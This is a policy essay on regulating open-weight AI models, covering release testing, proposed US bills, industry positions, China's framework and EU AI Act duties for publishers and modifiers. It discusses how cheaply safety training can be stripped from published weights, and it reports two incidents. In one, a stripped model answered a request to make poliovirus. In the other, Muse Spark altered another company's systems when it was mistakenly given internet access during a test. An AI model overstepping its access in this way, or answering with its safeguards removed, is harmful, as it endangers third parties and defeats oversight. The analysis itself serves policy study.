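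But Z.AI announced how long the delay would last before it had finished testing. It also chose the partners and made the final decision. It might have waited longer if the results had been bad, but no outsider could have forced it to. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no planned end date.

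The stronger safeguards also seem to have done little against people trying to remove them. As the previous section described, Anthropic's researchers later defeated them in most attempts, and stripping the model was cheap. The important question before release was therefore whether the stripped model was safe enough to publish. Z.AI published scores measuring the model's skill on two hacking tests, but there was no agreed threshold for how much hacking skill is acceptable in a publicly released model.

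Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of choosing the right way to give people access, though this is partly Z.AI's account of its own decision. Still, a leading open-weight developer accepted a short delay and then published, which weakens the claim that any check before release would end open-weight development.

### Is a review pointless if anyone can strip the model?

In August 2026, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on open models but thinks they should go through the same review as closed ones.

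One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test of the closed version 1.1, the testing company mistakenly gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the newer version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse that version from testing just for that reason.

The usual objection is that the assessor would approve a model with its safeguards in place, but criminals would use it with them removed. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is weak because a company that sells fine-tuning can screen customers' data and cancel their accounts.

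Many people will use the published version of an open model, or adapt it for harmless purposes, and a review can find faults that would affect them. The Muse Spark incident happened without anyone removing the model's safety training. Testing a model's refusals reveals little about what criminals could do with it, because they can remove the refusals. To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, the assessor should therefore remove them before testing. If the model still can't do much harm, a criminal gains little by doing the same.

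Reviewing open and closed models equally requires different tests. An assessor who checks only how each model behaves with its safeguards on credits the open model with protection that users can remove. A fair review would hold both models to the same limit on likely harm and test each one in the forms that attackers could realistically obtain.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, but it may not be able to enforce a ban once copies exist. Enforcement is simpler before publication, at least when the publisher is within the government's reach, because the government has only one company to deal with and no public copies to find.

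### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement in July 2026 after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

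Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, and proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Test results, rather than prior assumptions, should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

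Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disputes its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so early access helps them more with hacking than with biology, which is a good reason to judge the two separately.

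Amodei does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed, and these details matter most for open weights. The argument from irreversibility is a case for giving someone the power to approve or refuse a release. A rule that required testing but allowed release whatever the result would only be a disclosure rule. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. That is a large condition, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

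### What Congress was offered

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that leaked in October 2026 and would fill some of these gaps. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after the assessment to report it.

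Requiring harm to be "imminent" works poorly for open weights. When a publisher releases Heron, the harm may still depend on one stranger removing its safety training the next month and another using the altered model the month after. A court could reasonably find that no attack was imminent at release. By the time an attack was imminent, the weights would already be public, and the government could no longer block their release. A better test for open-weight models would be how likely serious harm is over the whole time that people can use the weights.

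Hashim (2026) criticizes the draft more broadly in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, arguing that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already is. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety plans, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models. The government would also get emergency power to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". States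 could pass stricter laws.

Critics say that the SAFE AI Act would require a licence to publish a model and make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. The sponsors mention neither measure in their announcement and were still asking for comments on the forthcoming text, so neither claim is confirmed. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model is different from a licence, which every developer would need before publishing. The emergency power also has the same timing problem as Anthropic's draft, unless officials can use it before the weights are released.

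The other proposals differ on who could stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted federal power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would override state AI laws. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and would license independent verifiers. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft.

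Any US licensing system may also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Would approval favour large closed developers?

The companies that most openly support testing often sell closed models, so their competitors suspect their motives. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and argues that restrictions would push developers around the world to build on other countries' technology. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. The industry letter also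 argues on safety grounds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Supporters of testing reply that small developers would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would set thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. These would protect start-ups and universities, but the tests would still cover firms such as Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish models close to the leading ones and compete most directly with the large closed developers.

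A strict test would also burden open developers more than closed ones. If a closed model does badly, its developer can add filters, limit who uses it and go on selling it. The developer of an equally capable open model may have to keep the weights private, and so lose the openness that attracted its customers. There is a good reason for treating them differently, since only the closed developer can still control its model after release. But a strict test would tend to leave the most capable models with closed developers, and supporters of approval should count that as a drawback of their policy.

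The value of testing models before release depends largely on the assessor's speed and independence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Under that proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up. Without the deadline, however, an underfunded assessor could block models by being slow.

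Delay matters more to open-weight publishers because their models are usually behind closed ones. A two-week review would add little to a gap of about three months, but a three-month review of open models alone would double it. If closed models waited as long, the gap would stay about the same, which is a practical reason to review both.

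## The case for free publication and rules on harmful use

Many technology companies, and some researchers, oppose restrictions on releasing model weights and want the law to punish harmful use instead. They argue that publishing a general tool harms nobody by itself and that the worst misuses are already crimes. They add that limits on American publishers would leave foreign models available, and that open models help people find and repair faults.

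### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this position is the industry letter quoted in the previous section, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia organised the letter while the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models. Twenty-five organisations signed the first version, dated 24 July, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Masnick writes that coverage soon focused on the absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that OpenAI and Google signed days later. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The longer list Microsoft published includes Amazon, SpaceX and many security companies, but not Anthropic.

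The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, as a normal technique, and want narrower laws against unlawful copying from closed models.

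Many of the letter's signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies rent out the servers. Profit explains OpenAI's and Google's support less well, since their leading models are closed, but they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights.

In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models, citing benefits across many industries, including lower AI costs (Dille, 2026).

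### Punishing the misuse

Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital's staff or for a criminal. A ban on publishing Heron takes it away from both, while a law against breaking into hospitals affects only the criminal, whatever tool the criminal used. Under such a law, lawmakers don't have to predict which models will be dangerous or agree on how much hacking skill is too much for a model to have.

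Much of the law needed to punish harmful use already exists. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order names existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud and creates no new offence. Making a biological weapon is also a crime, whether the maker learned how from a model or a textbook. If courts treat weights as protected speech, the case for punishing misuse instead of publication is even stronger.

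Governments already tolerate many tools that can be used for harm. Anyone can download programs that scan networks for weaknesses, and both security staff and criminals use them. But those programs are of limited use to someone who doesn't understand networks, while a capable model can supply some of that understanding. If it does, more people can commit serious crimes, and the police have more people to deter or catch. The comparison with ordinary tools is therefore weakest for the models that replace the most expertise.

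### Foreign models and displaced users

An American rule that stopped the publisher of Heron would not affect Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3. While American open-weight models are behind, an attacker who wants the strongest one would choose a Chinese model anyway. The rule would therefore barely hinder that attacker, but it would deprive American customers of a domestic alternative. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) takes this view, and its subtitle says that fear of open-source AI "is ceding ground to China".

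A joint report by House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, supports part of this argument. It found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through American phone networks, which cost billions of dollars to remove. Their first group of recommendations calls for building an American alternative, but they also want the government to find out which models are in use and to set lasting rules.

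The argument is stronger against restrictions on American publishers alone than against testing in general. A rule that applied to every model sold or hosted in the United States would also cover Chinese ones, although people could still download them elsewhere. MacCarthy proposes that all models be required to comply with safety rules to enter the American market, and thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate.

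Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly that restrictions move risk around without reducing it much. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is mainly concerned with countries that cannot train leading models. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For many of the others, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server is the most practical way to use AI without sending data abroad. Gomes expects that if those models disappeared, people would turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and providers beyond the reach of Western law, and regulators would see less of how people use AI.

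The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many gave up. A government would need to know that to judge whether a restriction had reduced the danger overall.

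Gomes proposes letting weights circulate freely while supervising the computers that run them. Chips would produce a verifiable record of their work, and those without one would be limited in how much computing they could do. An international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system.

This would be hard to apply to stripped models. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing to reach the thresholds in European law, and limits on chips would have the same problem. To catch such small jobs, the system would have to record ordinary users' activity in great detail. It would also miss the many older chips that people already own. Gomes acknowledges that a transition would have to deal with both old hardware and civil liberties.

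### What openness does for defenders

The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that many outside teams can examine an open model, find its faults and improve its safeguards. The evidence for these two claims differs.

Suppose a hospital's security team uses Heron to search its own software and finds ten flaws. If the team repairs all ten before anyone attacks, publishing the model has made the hospital safer. But if the repairs take a month and a criminal with the same model can find one of the flaws in a day, publication has made the hospital less safe for at least that month. The result depends on how quickly defenders can act as well as on how good the model is, and small organisations may run old software for years.

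Defenders could also use closed models, which are usually stronger. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking and related skills. A company with access to a closed model could therefore have months to look for flaws before attackers had an open model of the same strength. Under the June executive order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

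The case for open models is stronger where closed ones are unsuitable because of price, sensitive data or refusals like those Hugging Face encountered after its break-in. In those situations, open weights give defenders protection that an approved-customer scheme might not.

The letter's argument about attack and defence concerns cybersecurity. It doesn't mention biological weapons, where Amodei's objection about the slowness of vaccines is hard to answer.

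The second claim, about examining the models themselves, is well supported. Much of the research on removable safeguards, including Hossain and colleagues' comparison of 21 models, depended on published weights.

The signatories compare open-weight models with open-source software, which public scrutiny can make more secure. The comparison holds for finding faults but is weaker for fixing them, because people who chose a model with its safety training removed don't want the fix. The publisher can still apply what researchers learn to its next model.

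### The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants the government to encourage open releases as well as permit them. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, argues that American companies publish weights too irregularly for other firms to plan around, so those firms build on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The leading American labs withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

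Those labs also want something from Congress. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the labs have asked for a safe harbour, a rule protecting them from liability, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. Gupta and colleagues would grant it on these terms:

- A lab that claims the protection must commit to releasing open-weight versions of its models.
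- Those versions must be capable.
- The releases must follow a predictable schedule.
- Each model must pass an independent risk evaluation before its release.

The protection would cover cooperation on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. It would not be a safe harbour for publishers whose models other people misuse, and it would not settle who pays when a model stripped of its safety training does harm. A lab that didn't want the protection would have no duty to publish.

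Gupta and colleagues expect regular releases to lower prices, because any company with servers can run a published model and sell access to it. They also cite government-backed tests in which DeepSeek's models were much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American models were. This result is a good reason for a business to prefer an American model for ordinary use, but it matters much less for deliberate misuse, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

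The last condition brings the proposal close to the case for prior testing. An evaluator using worst-case testing would remove a model's refusals before deciding whether it passed. Congress would also have to decide what happens to a lab whose model fails. The lab could have a reason to welcome failure if it kept its antitrust protection without having to publish, but it would have a reason to press the evaluator for a pass if failing meant losing that protection. Requiring the lab to publish an older or weaker model instead might avoid both problems.

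### US policy since 2024

The US government has leaned towards free publication for several years, under presidents of both parties. In 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting the open-weight models then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, but did not rule out action later. It also recommended criteria for deciding which powerful models should be tested before their weights become widely available.

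The Trump administration more strongly encouraged open-source and open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and left the decision to publish with developers. By then, the government saw open American models partly as a way to compete with China.

The executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary review for the most capable models. The National Security Agency assesses models with a secret test of hacking skill and decides which ones qualify. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House stated that this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for publishing or distributing a model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

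Officials drew that distinction in the detailed framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August and citing several people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the document. The next day, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, confirmed that open-weight models were exempt and reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

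Tech Brew suggests that officials may have seen little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles, so the same checks would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

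That is true after release, but much less so before it. Until the publisher uploads Heron, the weights are on its own computers, as a closed model's are. According to Axios, the government planned to keep models under review in highly secure systems, with limits on staff access and detailed logs. The government could do the same for Heron during those 30 days. Because an open release can't be undone, a review at that stage matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

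Congress has considered more active support for open models. A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and develop policies that help the models compete. Only models that American persons develop and make available would qualify.

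The department would also have to study models from "foreign adversaries", including their safeguards against misuse and any help they could give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publicly compare them with American open models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. Evans's summary lists no matching study of the dangers of American models, although an American model with its safety training removed could give an attacker the same kind of help.

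The bill was still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Untraceable users and catastrophes

The case for punishing misuse depends on finding the person responsible, but nobody logs the requests of someone who runs Heron-Free on their own computer. The police may still find that person through payments, network traffic or purchases of materials, as they find criminals who never used AI. Without logs, though, the police lose an early warning and may never learn which model the criminal used.

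This weakens deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang expects to make $1 million from an attack and the police catch one such gang in ten. If the gang weighs the expected penalty against the gain, only a penalty equivalent to losing more than $10 million will deter it. If running the model privately cuts the chance of capture to one in twenty, the penalty must exceed the equivalent of $20 million. Governments can raise penalties for fraud and hacking, but not indefinitely.

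Someone who wants to kill thousands of people, and perhaps expects to die as well, may not care about the penalty. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, used a Chinese model whose safety training had been removed. Yoon told it that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, though the demonstration doesn't show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it. Ideally, a prosecutor would learn of this kind of request before an outbreak.

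One reply from supporters of free publication is that the police can use criminal law before a catastrophe happens. Attempting or conspiring to build a biological weapon is a crime, so they can act when someone buys materials or recruits help. They would have fewer chances to intervene if AI allowed one person to do work that used to take a group.

Another reply is to make attacks harder, whichever model the attacker uses. The June executive order takes this approach to hacking. It tells agencies to strengthen their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry share the work of finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Such measures also work against foreign models and stolen closed models, which no American rule on publication could do. But they take years to reach every hospital and water company, while new models appear every few months.

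Supporters can also point out that restrictions achieve little when attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere. This argument is weaker the more risk a release adds beyond that of existing models, and it fails for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything else available.

Gomes concedes that legal liability mostly influences commercial firms and does not address non-commercial misuse. A medical software firm that sells a modified Heron has assets, customers and a reputation to protect, while the pseudonymous modifier who uploads Heron-Free may have none that a court can reach.

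The letter's signatories would answer that governments should respond to demonstrated harms, not speculation. That is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, because these crimes are frequent and each does limited damage, so governments can learn from the early cases and change the rules. But the first engineered pandemic could be a disaster, and by then people would already have copies of the weights.

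To deal with this problem, the NTIA recommended criteria for testing before release, and Gupta and colleagues require an independent evaluation. The industry letter favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but does not specify what test result should stop a release or when restrictions would no longer be premature.

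## The case for dividing duties among publishers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

Testing before release puts most of the burden on the publisher, and criminal law puts it on whoever uses the model to do harm. A third group of proposals also covers those who modify a model, host it or build products on it, and makes each party responsible for what it can control.

The publisher of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can choose the training data, test the model with its refusals removed and decide whether to upload it, but it can't see what anyone does with a copy. The medical software firm that fine-tunes Heron can test its own version, which the publisher may never see. A website that stores the files can delete Heron-Free, and the company behind a chat app can add filters and keep logs. If a law made the publisher filter the requests that strangers send to Heron-Free, the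 publisher could comply only by never releasing Heron.

California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to control their models and derivatives and to have a way to shut them down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The governor vetoed it, and newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out the shutdown requirement.

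### The Partnership on AI's fifteen measures

An early attempt to divide the duties came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups. In April 2024 it held a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub on how to make open models safer. The resulting document, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, lists fifteen measures and suggests who should carry out each.

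Publishers are mainly responsible for filtering training data, testing for misuse, writing guidance for users and choosing a licence that forbids harmful uses. Modifiers support the first three of these tasks. Publishers and deployers share the job of labelling AI-made content, since a publisher can supply a hidden watermark but a deployer has to keep it switched on.

The document uses the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent to show how the parties' duties fit together. The publisher screens the training data, and both the publisher and the modifier can add filters. The host removes models tailored to making such images, and the deployer detects attempts to make them and lets people report them. Social media companies, which never handle the model, can limit how far the images spread. If one party fails, the others may still prevent some of the harm.

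Dividing duties works less well for hacking. When someone downloads Heron-Free and runs it at home, there is no deployer, and no social media company sees the result. After the download, none of the parties with duties has further contact with that person.

Partnership on AI also points out that one company often has several roles. A host that runs models for its customers can monitor use much as a deployer can, so it makes sense to give it similar duties, but a host that only stores model files can't see how people use them. The duties therefore have to depend on what a company does with a particular model, which is harder to write into law than a list of company types.

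The document also distinguishes reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor judgement, from deliberate misuse. It recommends that product safety rules address both, and suggests that misuse may also call for wider public measures such as biosecurity. The medical software firm might weaken Heron's refusals by accident and never test for it. A duty to test would probably fix that, because the firm wants a safe product and has customers to lose. The person who made Heron-Free removed the refusals on purpose, so requiring them to test whether the refusals still work would achieve nothing.

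### China's framework and DeepSeek's policy

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, divides responsibility in a similar way. It released the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models in the previous year's version.

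TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises closed models because one company designs their safety mechanisms and outsiders have trouble checking them. It criticises open models because people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy at once. The framework calls for separate duties for developers, service providers and users, and gives separate guidance for building models, deploying applications, running them and using them.

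The open-source provisions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework ask developers and open-source communities to work out shared rules. According to Tse and colleagues, these rules should state the risks of a downloaded model, the security responsibilities of the people who download it, and prohibited uses. A state television report, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), adds that companies are to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Officials want companies' own assessments to be combined with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

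The framework is non-binding guidance. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Such guidance could matter a great deal to a company such as Moonshot or Z.AI, which has to stay on good terms with Chinese regulators, but it matters much less to a pseudonymous modifier abroad. The framework also lists developers, providers and users without separately listing modifiers, who could fall under any of the three.

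DeepSeek's new policy shows how a publisher might carry out its share of the duties. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that on 3 December the company published a summary of how it manages four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each planned release one of three levels for each risk.

- At the lowest level, the model is less risky than the strongest in a reference group of open-weight models, and DeepSeek may publish the weights.
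- At the middle level, it matches or exceeds that model but remains below a reference group of leading models. DeepSeek must test it without its guardrails, consider a staged release and get approval from an internal ethics committee. It must also give priority to safeguards that still work after release.
- At the highest level, the model matches or exceeds the leading group. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

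DeepSeek takes nearly all of the measures in its policy before it publishes a model. After publication, it promises to follow public reports and research about its models and to accept complaints through a contact channel. It doesn't promise to track derivatives, and it couldn't keep such a promise. The policy fairly describes what a publisher can control, but DeepSeek's own staff decide whether the company has followed it.

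### What open models escape under EU law

The EU AI Act makes this kind of division legally binding, but unevenly. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to "providers", usually the developers that put the models on the EU market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's website is still the provider, and storing the files doesn't make the website one.

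The amount of computing used in training, usually measured by the total number of basic arithmetic operations, largely determines which duties apply. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

| Type of model | What its publisher must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, without a qualifying open-source licence | Keep technical documentation for regulators; give information to firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
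| General-purpose, with a qualifying open-source licence | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose with systemic risk, under any licence | Meet all four duties in the first row; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |

To qualify for the exemption in the second row, a publisher must release the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely, and must also release information about the model's architecture and use. The guidelines exclude models whose licence allows only research or requires very large companies to ask permission, as well as models that the publisher charges for. Some models that people loosely call open source therefore get no exemption.

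The reasoning is that a regulator needs less paperwork when anyone can inspect the model. But the weights don't reveal how the publisher trained or tested it. If Heron qualifies for the exemption, the medical software firm can read its architecture but might still not know which harmful requests the publisher tested, or how easily fine-tuning weakens the refusals. Dividing duties depends on each party passing on this kind of information, and the Act lets the publisher of an ordinary open model leave most of it out.

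### When the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale because the model is unusually capable or widely used. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The publisher must then notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. CSIS notes that regulators can also designate a model below the threshold.

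Few models cross the threshold. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, makes the same distinction. Its transparency chapter exempts open-source models without systemic risk, its copyright chapter applies to everyone, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

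A publisher in this last group must consider modification before releasing a model. The Act's introductory text lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect systemic risk, along with how a company releases its model. An assessment that covered Heron only with its refusals intact would therefore omit something the publisher is supposed to consider under the law. The Code calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, with allowance for how the company distributes the model.

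Since no known safeguard in the weights can withstand every such attack, a publisher whose model would be too dangerous without its refusals would have to reduce the dangerous ability itself or keep the weights private. In practice, this part of the Act comes close to the case for testing before release, except that the publisher makes the decision and needs no advance approval.

The Code adds some outside scrutiny. CSIS reports that signatories must use external evaluators unless they can't find suitable experts or the model is similar to one already considered safe enough. Both exceptions leave room for judgement. A new version of Heron might resemble the old one in ordinary use but be much better at hacking once its safety training is removed, so the comparison should include versions without that training.

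Publishers still have duties after releasing a model, but they can do less to fulfil them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories should update their safety frameworks after incidents or significant changes in a model or its environment. A popular version with the safety training removed could reasonably count as such a change. Signatories must also report serious incidents, and CSIS gives deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other harms. Those deadlines are demanding even for a company that runs its own model, and a publisher of weights may never find out that an attacker used its model.

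Özcan and colleagues report that the Code recognizes this difficulty. It encourages publishers of open weights to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users. The European Commission (2025) presents the safety chapter as one way to comply with the Act, so a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them another way.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

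A modifier can also become the provider of the new model. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose that Heron has 100 billion weights and that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵. The person who makes Heron-Free fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million word fragments, which is a generous amount for removing refusals. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each fragment, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights:

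6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 1.7 million times less than the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train Heron on nearly 17 trillion word fragments, about a third of the number the same formula gives for the original training.

Even fine-tuning Heron on 300 million word fragments, as in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, would take only 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/50,000 of the number needed. Someone who removed the refusals by editing the weights directly might do almost no training.

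Many publishers don't disclose how much computing they used to train their models. If a modifier can't find or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines lower the threshold to a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is still over 500,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning in the example.

The test makes sense for modifications that add ability, since large gains have often needed a lot of training. It spares the medical software firm and thousands of others from being treated as Heron's developers. Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold usually has to document only the changes, though one who does so with a systemic-risk model takes on systemic-risk duties. CSIS describes fine-tuners' obligations in general as light.

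Computing power is a poor measure of lost safety, because removing a model's safety training only unlocks abilities it already has. A test based on computing power would cover a company that spent heavily to make a model better at translating legal documents, but not a person who removed the model's refusals over a weekend.

### Whether another rule catches the person who strips a model

The compute test is only a guide to the broader legal question, so the Commission could argue that removing Heron's safety training significantly changed its systemic risk, however little computing it took. The wording that Tse and colleagues describe seems to allow this argument. But a court might hesitate to impose a provider's duties on someone who had followed the Commission's published threshold. The argument would be stronger against a modifier who advertised the model's usefulness for crime.

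Another obstacle is that the Act's rules for providers cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model itself is free. The rules would probably apply to a company that gives away Heron-Free to attract customers, but they may not apply to a hobbyist who uploads it with no commercial purpose, regardless of the effect on systemic risk.

The firm that puts Heron-Free into a chat app is easier for regulators to reach. If it offers the app in the EU, it must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and it may not use the model for practices that the Act bans outright. Stricter rules apply if the app makes decisions in sensitive areas such as hiring. None of these rules creates a general duty to refuse help with malicious software, so an app that gives such help could still comply with most of the Act if it tells users they are talking to a machine.

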